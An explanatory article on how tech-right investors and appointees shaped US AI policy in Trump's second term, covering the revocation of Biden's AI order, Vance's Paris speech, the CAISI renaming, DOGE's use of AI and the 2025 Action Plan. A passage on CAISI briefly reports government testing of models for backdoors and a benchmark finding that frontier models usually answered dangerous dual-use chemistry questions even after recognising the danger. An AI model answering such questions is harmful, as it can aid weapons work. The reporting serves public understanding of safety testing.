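# The tech right and AI policy in the second Trump administration

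## The tech right takes office and Biden's AI order is revoked

The tech right is a loose group of Silicon Valley investors, company founders and allied politicians who moved to the Republican side around the 2024 US presidential election, partly over technology regulation. After Donald Trump won, several of them took posts in or near the White House and took charge of much of the government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2025 Trump revoked President Joe Biden's main order on AI. His administration published an AI Action Plan that July and fought long disputes over AI chip exports and state AI laws.

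A Republican president with no allies in Silicon Valley might have made many of the same decisions. Most of the evidence for which decisions were due to the newcomers is in dates, job titles and the wording of official documents.

### Who belongs to the tech right

The term "tech right" seems to come from *Understanding the Tech Right*, an essay by the political commentator Richard Hanania that RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) dates to 2023. Hanania applied it to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to the investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, and to several others. In his view, they combined the right's acceptance of inequality with the left's openness to change. They favoured free markets and Bitcoin and disliked diversity programmes, but unlike most libertarians they were happy for the state to fund advanced science.

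Hanania wrote that some on the tech right thought people who fear an AI catastrophe have a good argument. Musk, for example, wrote on X in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill placing safety duties on developers of the largest models, while Andreessen's firm campaigned against it. The tech right therefore includes more than the accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation.

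By 2025 journalists commonly used the label "tech right". The Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard's views on trade* applied it to Musk, Andreessen and Sacks, but added that the tech industry as a whole still leaned Democratic. Before the election, The New York Review of Books had described Trump's supporters as a minority of the industry's elite. The writer Jasmine Sun complained on jasmi.news that left-wing commentators applied the label to tech founders who defended skilled immigration, simply because founders are bosses, although many of them had probably voted for Kamala Harris.

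Most of the group were late to support Trump. In 2016, Andreessen and Sacks backed Hillary Clinton, while Thiel spoke for Trump at the Republican convention (Fortune, 2024). As late as 2023, Hanania listed Sacks and Musk among the major supporters of Ron DeSantis, Trump's rival for the nomination.

### What Biden's order required

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Most of its provisions were tasks for the government itself. The Department of Homeland Security had to write security guidelines, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had to produce guidance on generative AI, and large agencies had to appoint chief AI officers.

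The part that bound companies was short, and it rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications, counted over the whole training run) had to report three kinds of information to the government:

- its training activities and the measures protecting them
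- who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model.

The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity.

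In October 2023 no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had used about a fifth of that. The reporting duty was therefore aimed at future frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time. It was binding, although TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) described the order's contents as voluntary commitments. It did not create a licence, so a company that filed its reports could train and release any model it liked.

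### The complaint against Biden

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump on their podcast in July 2024. They gave three reasons, according to Fortune (2024). One was a proposed 25% tax on unrealised capital gains for people worth more than $100 million. A founder's wealth is mostly shares that are hard to sell, so founders would have had to give up part of their company each year to pay tax on a paper profit. Another was the regulation of cryptocurrency. They accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of attacking the industry case by case without ever setting out rules. Fortune pointed out that they left out the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, which had prompted much of the scrutiny.

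The remaining reason was AI. Andreessen said Order 14110 would create an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies large enough to comply with its rules. He was alleging regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to hold back competitors.

He supported it with an often-repeated account of meetings at the White House in May 2024. In the version he gave the New York Times in January 2025, which Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reproduced at length, senior officials told him that AI would be limited to two or three large companies under direct government control, with no start-ups. When he objected that nobody could ban open-source AI because it is only mathematics and code, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again. In December 2024, he had told the journalist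 Bari Weiss that the officials advised him outright not to fund AI start-ups.

It is hard to know how far to believe this account. TechCrunch noted that nobody outside the meetings knew whom Andreessen had met or how the others remembered the conversation. Weiss asked Sam Altman about the story, since OpenAI, which he heads, would presumably have been among the protected companies. Altman said he did not think it was true. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes him as saying of his own meetings with the administration, "Never anything like that." Altman had an interest in denying the story, but he also called the Biden White House ineffective in the same conversation. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, reported that Sacks repeated Andreessen's version in March 2026. This does not corroborate it, because Andreessen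 names only himself and Horowitz as the visitors.

The order's text gives the story little support, since the order set no limit on the number of companies and gave no official the power to choose among them. Andreessen also changed his emphasis, from calling the tax proposal the "final straw" in July 2024 to saying in January 2025 that the threat to AI had driven him into politics. He had published an essay against AI regulation in June 2023, almost a year before the meetings. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he traced his break with the Democrats to 2013, when young employees of social media companies began to press for rules on hate speech and misinformation. The meetings probably hardened a view he already held. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* counted at least $4.5 million in donations from him to pro-Trump groups.

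### The people and their posts

On 5 December 2024 Trump named David Sacks his "White House AI & Crypto Czar". Sacks had worked at PayPal with Musk and Thiel, later invested in their companies SpaceX and Palantir, and ran the venture firm Craft Ventures. He had also held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that June. The new post did not require Senate confirmation. Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary federal official who may work up to 130 days a year and keep outside business interests under looser rules. He did not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets, but he had to recuse himself from matters that could affect them (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*).

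"Czar" is an informal title with no legal meaning. Sacks ran no agency and could not issue rules, and Axios wrote in *Trump picks David Sacks as his AI guy* that he looked more like an adviser. Any authority he had would come from his access to Trump and the tasks Trump's orders assigned him.

Michael Kratsios received a more conventional post, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), with the additional rank of assistant to the president. Trump chose him on 22 December, and the Senate confirmed him in March 2025 by 74 votes to 25. Kratsios had once been Thiel's chief of staff. In Trump's first term he was the government's chief technology officer and helped produce a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI. He later became an executive at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. He belongs to the tech right by background, but almost any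 second Trump administration would have considered him for a post.

That is much less true of Sriram Krishnan, whom Trump named on the same day as senior policy adviser on AI at OSTP. Krishnan joined Andreessen Horowitz as a general partner in 2021, led its London office from 2023 and left in November 2024. Sacks recruited him, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' ties to business. Sacks left the czar's post in 2026, and Krishnan was preparing to follow in June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

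JD Vance, the vice president, was the only one of them to hold elected office. He had worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm that Thiel co-founded, and Thiel spent about $15 million supporting his 2022 Senate campaign in Ohio. Lai and Lowenkron described him as close to Sacks as well. When Trump picked him as running mate, Mary Harrington called him the "tech titans' favourite" in UnHerd (2024). Vance also criticized the largest technology companies, which pleased investors in small ones and gave him credibility with voters who distrusted the whole industry.

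Musk had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump. In November 2024 Trump chose him and the biotech entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy to lead the planned Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body inside the executive branch. Ramaswamy dropped out by inauguration day. Musk, who also owned the AI company xAI, served as a special government employee, as did Sacks. In February 2025 a White House official told a federal court that Musk was a senior adviser with no formal authority to make government decisions, but few people in Washington thought this reflected his actual influence.

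Andreessen took no post. After the election he spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida residence. He called himself an unpaid volunteer for DOGE and told Weiss that he had sat in on interviews with candidates for office. Any lasting effect he had on AI policy may well have come through the choice of appointees.

### The quarrel over skilled immigration

Krishnan's appointment set off the first open fight between the tech right and the populist right, the part of Trump's coalition that distrusts large technology companies and often favours limits on AI. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, found a November post in which Krishnan had urged Musk to remove country caps on green cards, which grant permanent residence. The caps limit citizens of any one country to about 7% of the employment-based green cards issued each year, and Indian engineers may wait decades for one. Loomer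 took the post as a call for unlimited immigration. Sacks replied that Krishnan wanted to change how the government allocates green cards and had not asked for more of them.

Within days the argument moved to the H-1B, a temporary work visa that American technology companies use to hire many of their foreign engineers. Ramaswamy wrote that companies hired foreign engineers because American culture had come to prize mediocrity. Musk promised to go to war to defend the visa. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, called the programme a scam and Musk an enemy of American workers.

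In 2023, Hanania had named immigration as a point on which the two camps differed, but he expected the tech right to play down such differences for the sake of the alliance. Trump sided with Musk on 28 December, telling the New York Post that he had always liked the visas, and Krishnan kept his job. In September 2025, however, Trump signed a proclamation putting a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. The tech right could protect its own appointments, but it could not keep the policy it wanted on immigration, an issue the populists cared about strongly.

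### The revocation of 20 January

Trump revoked Biden's AI policy and announced his own in two orders issued three days apart, though summaries often describe them as one. Only one of the two shows signs of the tech right's involvement.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, the Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It revokes 78 Biden actions, made up of 67 executive orders and 11 memoranda. The AI order appears more than halfway down the list, between an order on Covid-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section cites diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" as reasons for the whole list, and does not mention AI.

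Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order long before the investors joined him. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, five weeks after Biden signed it, he said he would cancel it on day one. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge and called instead for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The promise helped bring Andreessen and Horowitz to Trump, by their own account. They read the platform passage aloud when they explained their endorsement, and Horowitz said it sounded like a good plan, in an exchange quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*.

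Other Republicans and business groups wanted the same thing. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had called the draft order "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures", and the US Chamber of Commerce attacked the finished version. Republican voters were less hostile. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 64% of them supported the order. Technology donors may have influenced the platform's wording, since Sacks held his fundraiser a month before the party adopted it. But they cannot have inspired the 2023 pledge, because the best-known of them were backing another candidate at the time. Trump would almost certainly have revoked Order 14110 without them.

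### The new policy of 23 January

Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), set a new direction by making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The phrase about human flourishing comes from the party platform. According to its introduction, the order "revokes certain existing AI policies", but none of its clauses revokes anything, and it refers to Order 14110 as already revoked. This helps explain the confusion between the two orders.

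The new order also required three officials to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. They were the assistant to the president for science and technology (Kratsios), the special advisor for AI and crypto (Sacks) and the national security adviser. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, as far as the law allowed. The same three officials had 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan.

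On 20 January, Trump had assigned the review of everything done under the 78 revoked actions to the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, the White House's usual coordinators. Three days later he gave the AI part of that review to Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser, and the two directors kept only a consulting role in the action plan. Sacks, a part-time adviser whom the Senate had never confirmed, still could not repeal a rule himself, but the new order gave him a share in deciding which rules agencies should reconsider and what would replace them. A different Republican president could have signed a very similar policy statement but would have been unlikely to give those tasks to a venture capitalist.

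### What lapsed and what survived

The revocation immediately ended companies' duty to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and hand over their test results. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finished it, so no reporting requirement remained. In 2026 the same administration was discussing a formal government review of new models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

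Much of Biden's AI policy survived, because revoking an order does not undo completed work or work that rests on another legal basis. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's technical guidance stayed available. The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, kept its voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and was renamed in June 2025. Biden's separate order of 14 January 2025, on building AI data centres on federal land, was not among the 78 revoked and stood until July. Trump asked only for a review of Biden's national security memoranda, including one from October 2024 on military and intelligence uses of AI.

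The government's own use of AI needed new rules because a 2020 law required guidance on it. Trump gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda, M-24-10 on how agencies use AI and M-24-18 on how they buy it. OMB issued the replacements on 3 April 2025, ten days late.

The first of them, M-25-21, tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove internal obstacles to it. It keeps much of the Biden structure, including agencies' chief AI officers and the requirement to publish inventories of the AI systems they use. OMB merged the two sensitive categories in Biden's memorandum, AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety, into one called "high-impact AI". This covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences for people, such as a refusal of benefits. Agencies had a year to start testing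 such systems before use, assessing their likely effects, monitoring them, keeping human oversight and offering people a way to appeal. They had to stop using any system that fell short. OMB dropped the earlier instructions on equity and on letting people opt out of automated decisions.

M-25-22, on purchasing, directs agencies to prefer American AI products and to avoid contracts that tie them to one supplier. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models unless the agency explicitly agrees.

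Both memoranda are milder than the language used in January, and the tech right had less to do with them. Trump had assigned the revision to the budget director, Russell Vought, in coordination with Kratsios, and his instruction gave Sacks's post no role. Vought is a conservative of the older Washington kind who had run the same office in Trump's first term.

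## Vance's Paris speech and DOGE's use of AI

On 11 February 2025, less than three weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14179, Vance explained the new AI policy to foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris. It was his first foreign address as vice president. The first two summits in the series, held by Britain in 2023 and South Korea in 2024, had safety as their theme. President Emmanuel Macron of France had changed the theme to innovation and investment before Vance arrived, and he invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

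### The speech

Vance spoke for about 15 minutes. He began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and announced four points, which Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) transcribes in full.

Vance's first point was that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide. He said the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American-designed and American-made chips, and that other countries were welcome as partners and customers. Without naming China, he warned them against buying from authoritarian governments, whose cheap cameras and 5G equipment he described as a way into a nation's information systems.

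His second point was that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, for making American companies police "so-called misinformation". He also said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

Vance then promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would never become a tool of censorship. As an example of bias, he cited image generators that had drawn George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. This part of the speech followed party policy, since the Republican platform had already tied AI to free speech.

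Vance's last point was that AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings". He said too many of the industry's leaders missed this when they talked about replacing workers. Musk, for example, had predicted in 2023 that a time would come when nobody needed a job. Vance promised American workers a seat at the table in every major policy decision and linked AI to a "worker first" approach to immigration. These positions were closer to those of the populist right than to those of the investors who had backed him.

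The speech's best-known line, that the AI future is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", comes from a passage about energy. Vance had just complained that friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids while AI needed more electricity and chips. He went on to say that the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters." He did not say which concerns he would keep, or who should deal with them. The only dangers he discussed at any length were censorship and the theft or misuse of AI by hostile governments.

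A Republican vice president without ties to venture capital could have given most of the speech, and established Republican allies in Washington liked it. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, praised it as a rejection of precautionary regulation. Richards (2025), at the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift".

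### The regulatory capture argument

One passage does sound like the tech right. Vance turned Andreessen's complaint about an AI cartel into a general argument about safety rules:

1. Restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents, the companies that already lead the market.
2. The people who demand regulation most aggressively are very often those incumbents.
3. When a massive incumbent asks for a safety rule, governments should therefore ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent.

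Vance cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as evidence that rules favour incumbents. He said small firms must pay endless compliance costs or risk massive fines, and that some have blocked European users instead. The economic reasoning is sound, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A legal department that is a minor expense for Google could use up a start-up's budget.

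Vance's claim about who asks for regulation is weaker. He named no company, though he could have cited Altman, who asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 the following year. Some of the most persistent calls for safety rules also come from people with no market share to protect, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, published shortly before the summit.

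People also often draw a stronger conclusion from this argument than it supports. A company's selfish motive is a reason to look closely at a rule it proposes, but the rule may still protect the public. Sacks later used the same argument against Anthropic.

But legislators can exempt small firms, as Biden's order did in effect through its threshold of 10^26 operations. A small start-up could not have afforded such a training run, so the largest developers would have borne the cost alone, the opposite of what Vance feared. The GDPR applies to businesses of almost every size, so its effect on small firms is weak evidence about a rule with a high threshold.

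Defenders of Vance's view reply that thresholds do not stay high. Computing becomes cheaper, so each year more companies exceed a threshold set at a fixed number of operations, and the Commerce Department could have changed the number in Biden's order. A start-up that hopes to compete with OpenAI must also expect to exceed the threshold eventually. Many small companies also build their products on models that larger developers release for free, so they would lose access to new models if legal risk made those developers stop releasing them.

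These are good reasons to update thresholds and to be careful with licences and legal liability. They are much less persuasive against Biden's order, which only required companies to file reports.

### The summit declaration

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed it. The text was short and committed them to little. They agreed to promote access to AI, launch a public-interest platform and set up observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

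The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration for different reasons. CSIS noted that the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Trump's appointees objected to such language in every field, so the refusal can be explained without Silicon Valley's influence. The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. A Downing Street spokesperson denied that Britain was following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

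Macron answered Vance by defending regulation: "We need these rules for AI to move forward." Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke straight after Vance, who left without hearing her. The fact-checking charity Full Fact said Britain's refusal to sign the summit declaration risked its credibility on AI safety, while UKAI, a British trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision.

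People worried about advanced AI were unhappy with the declaration itself. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign because the text was too vague. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Safety had almost disappeared from the official documents, mostly by the French hosts' choice.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Days after the summit, Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its American counterpart into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators.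 The American institute, however, had never had the power to regulate anyone.

The same statement lists less dramatic tasks for CAISI, which stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangerous abilities, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick gave more weight to international competition. CAISI was to assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

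FedScoop, which covers federal technology, judged that the body's primary role was "more or less the same". Carvao (2025) argued instead that the new name marked a shift in focus from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Both views have some merit, but the testing record supports FedScoop's.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so testers could see what the models could do. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

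A research partnership with Scale AI, which began in February 2025 under the old name, produced a test in October 2026 of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

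The extra S in that title comes from another renaming in September 2026, when Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI (Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The administration hired and fired one director of the centre within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Critics feared political interference with its findings,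 while others thought being closer to Trump might bring it more money and influence.

### DOGE and its staff

Vance's speech and the renaming concerned policy towards the companies that make AI. Musk's DOGE used AI inside the government, mainly to decide what to cut, and had no authority over those companies.

Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025. The order turned the US Digital Service, a White House unit that repaired government websites and software, into the US DOGE Service. It also set up a temporary organisation, due to close on 4 July 2026. Agency heads had 30 days to set up DOGE teams of at least four people, and had to give DOGE access to their agencies' unclassified records and computer systems. The order's stated goal was to modernise federal technology, and it did not mention AI.

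Musk brought in people who had worked at his companies or had ties to them. Steve Davis, the head of Musk's tunnelling firm, ran much of the daily work. Wired identified six engineers aged 19 to 24, most with links to Musk's or Thiel's businesses. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer, took over the technology arm of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. He told his staff he wanted an "AI-first" agency in which AI agents would write much of the software.

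Sahil Lavingia, who joined DOGE in March 2025 and worked at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), had already tried this approach at Gumroad, his e-commerce company. He had laid off 75% of its staff and kept it going by "replacing every manual process with an automated one". The month he joined DOGE, its officials at the VA similarly proposed using more AI to consolidate veterans' benefit claims.

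The administration wanted to automate government, but DOGE's arrival also led to the departure of many employees who understood AI, including some of those best able to tell it where automation would fail. The Biden administration had hired more than 250 AI specialists by October 2024. Many were still on probation in February 2025, when agencies dismissed probationary employees in large numbers because they have few job protections. DOGE dismissed about 40 members of the old Digital Service that month, and another 21 resigned in protest. On 1 March the GSA closed 18F, its in-house software team.

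### The GSA chatbot

DOGE's least controversial project was a chatbot called GSAi. In March 2025 the GSA gave it to about 1,500 employees, who could use it to draft emails, summarise text and write code with models from Anthropic and Meta. The agency told them in an internal memo not to enter non-public information, which ruled out using it for much of their work. One employee told Wired that the chatbot was about as good as an intern and gave "generic and guessable" answers.

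The GSA nevertheless opened a similar service, USAi, to other agencies in August, with models from several companies. Large employers were buying such tools in 2025, and almost any administration would probably have done the same, though more slowly.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

Lavingia's own project was much riskier. In February Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Lavingia started at the VA on 17 March and the next day wrote a script to find contracts the department could do without, which it labelled "MUNCHABLE". AI wrote some of the code. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the list of contracts and showed them to half a dozen experts, who all called the script flawed.

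The script sent roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract to an older OpenAI model, with instructions to spare anything that directly supported patient care. It gave the model no information about how the VA works or which contracts the law requires. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including a core part of the VA's purchasing system and an internet service contract. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in public databases.

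The damage this did is harder to measure. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, and Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee later counted 655. But DOGE was choosing VA contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived, sometimes giving staff a few hours and 255 characters to object, so a contract on the list may have been cancelled for another reason. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

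The VA's press secretary defended the exercise, saying that nobody had ever reviewed all of the department's 76,000 contracts this way and that experts and senior staff checked each decision several times. Lavingia also said that no contract ended "without human review" and that VA staff had corrected the wrong values. He argued that nobody could have read so many contracts by hand in 30 days. With Musk's permission, he published the code, which let contractors see how the government was judging them.

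This is a reasonable argument for using software to sort many documents, but a weaker one for using this script, since reviewers in a hurry tend to start from the list they are given. Lavingia said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." DOGE dismissed him after he gave an interview to Fast Company magazine.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for research, books, archives and museums. In April 2025 it ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in the largest mass termination in its history. DOGE's lead investigators later admitted under oath that they had used ChatGPT to search for grants related in any way to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The NEH's chairperson signed the termination notices.

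Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ruled for them in a 143-page opinion and permanently barred the government from enforcing the grant terminations. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by choosing which grants to terminate based on the views they expressed, and had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also ruled that DOGE officials "lacked statutory authority to identify, select, or direct" the terminations (Washington Examiner, *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments*).

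According to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), McMahon also criticised the government for using AI to choose the grants and then blaming AI for the choices. A more accurate model would not have made the terminations lawful, because it is unlawful to pick out grants by viewpoint. The aim came from Trump's orders against diversity programmes, and most Republicans supported those orders. DOGE sped up the process and provided staff who had no legal power to make the decision.

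### Federal rules and the end of DOGE

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, close to his 130-day limit, but some of his recruits stayed on. Within a week Musk was publicly attacking Trump's tax and spending bill, and the two men fell out.

DOGE's most ambitious AI project became public after Musk had left. In July the Washington Post described an internal presentation on a tool that would review about 200,000 federal rules and flag those not required by law. DOGE expected to eliminate about half of the 200,000 by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there said it had misread the law in several places. A White House spokesman praised the team but said nobody had approved any plan.

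The tool could not repeal rules by itself, because an agency that wants to remove a rule must usually publish its proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that will hold up in court. AI can speed up the search for rules to remove and help draft the documents, but an agency that cannot explain its choice is likely to lose if it is sued. The tool's scale was new, but its aim was not, since Republicans had wanted fewer federal rules for decades.

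In November 2025, eight months before DOGE was due to close, Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, told Reuters that it no longer existed as a "centralized entity". His office had taken over many of its functions, and several of its staff had moved to permanent posts in other agencies. Kupor had joined the government from Andreessen Horowitz, where he was a managing partner.

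## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The action plan that Trump had ordered in January came out on 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline. It runs to 28 pages and contains more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, on subjects including power lines, job retraining and DNA screening. Trump signed three accompanying executive orders the same day.

Unlike the orders, the plan did not bind agencies. Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who drafted most of it, explained in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the plan contains no "shalls". He kept to steps agencies could take under existing laws and budgets. The plan therefore needed no vote in Congress, but OSTP could not make an agency carry it out.

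### How OSTP wrote the plan

On 6 February, OSTP announced a public request for comments, according to CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action*. It received just over 10,000. Ball said a small number were extremely useful, especially some on electricity for data centres. He also heard from dairy farmers, but never found enough concrete ideas for a section on agriculture.

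Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both sent long lists of requests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, gave less welcome advice. It urged the administration not to fight ideological bias in AI at all, because doing so could stifle experiments, and warned that new tariffs would work against American leadership. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, complained in *Open Markets Proposes Alternative to the OSTP's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* that OSTP was confusing innovation with the protection of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple.

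Ball noted in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the plan's official authors were Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Ball joined OSTP only in mid-April, according to MeriTalk. By the end of that month he had a draft that he later judged about 75% similar to the published text. He was able to write it quickly because he had done most of the research before he entered government.

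Getting agencies to agree took the next two and a half months. Usually every agency comments on the whole of a document like this. Ball instead sent each one only the passages that concerned it, which reduced objections and the risk of a leak. This meant running some 20 to 40 small negotiations at once. White House offices received the full text about a month before publication, and the agencies received it at the very end. When agencies disagreed, Ball usually made the decision because he controlled the draft. He also used AI models to predict their objections.

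Ball was neither an investor nor a founder. He said on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* that he had been a conservative since he was 18 and did not consider himself part of the "new tech right" (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He left the government in August 2025 for a Washington think tank and later joined OpenAI to build a policy team (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

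### Krishnan's part

*Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) credits Sacks and Krishnan with producing the plan and does not mention Ball. The two accounts are compatible if Sacks and Krishnan set the plan's direction and Ball wrote it, but they leave Krishnan's contribution unclear. The Revolving Door Project lists him among the plan's drafters, and The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* gives him a "central role", but neither connects him with a particular passage.

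His part in the order on "woke AI" is better documented. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) attributed the order's design to him and Sacks. He then became one of the plan's main promoters. At a conference in September 2025, he argued that winning the AI race depends on market share, meaning how much of the world runs on American chips and models (Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025)).

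The Next Web reported that Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, also helped broker the May 2026 testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI shortly before he left. The agreements extended the government testing of new models that had begun under Biden.

### The launch

The All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum, a group of legislators and technology investors, hosted the launch in a Washington auditorium under the title "Winning the AI Race". Sacks, one of All-In's four hosts, joined the other three on stage to interview guests including Vance, Kratsios and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, called the plan "an excellent blueprint". Both companies had announced a week earlier that the administration would let them sell some of their AI chips to China. Trump gave the main speech and signed the orders.

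Another Republican White House probably would not have presented its policy on an adviser's own podcast. That choice shows how close the administration was to these investors, but the plan's contents are better evidence of what the investors gained.

### The three pillars

The authors arranged the recommendations under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces all three.

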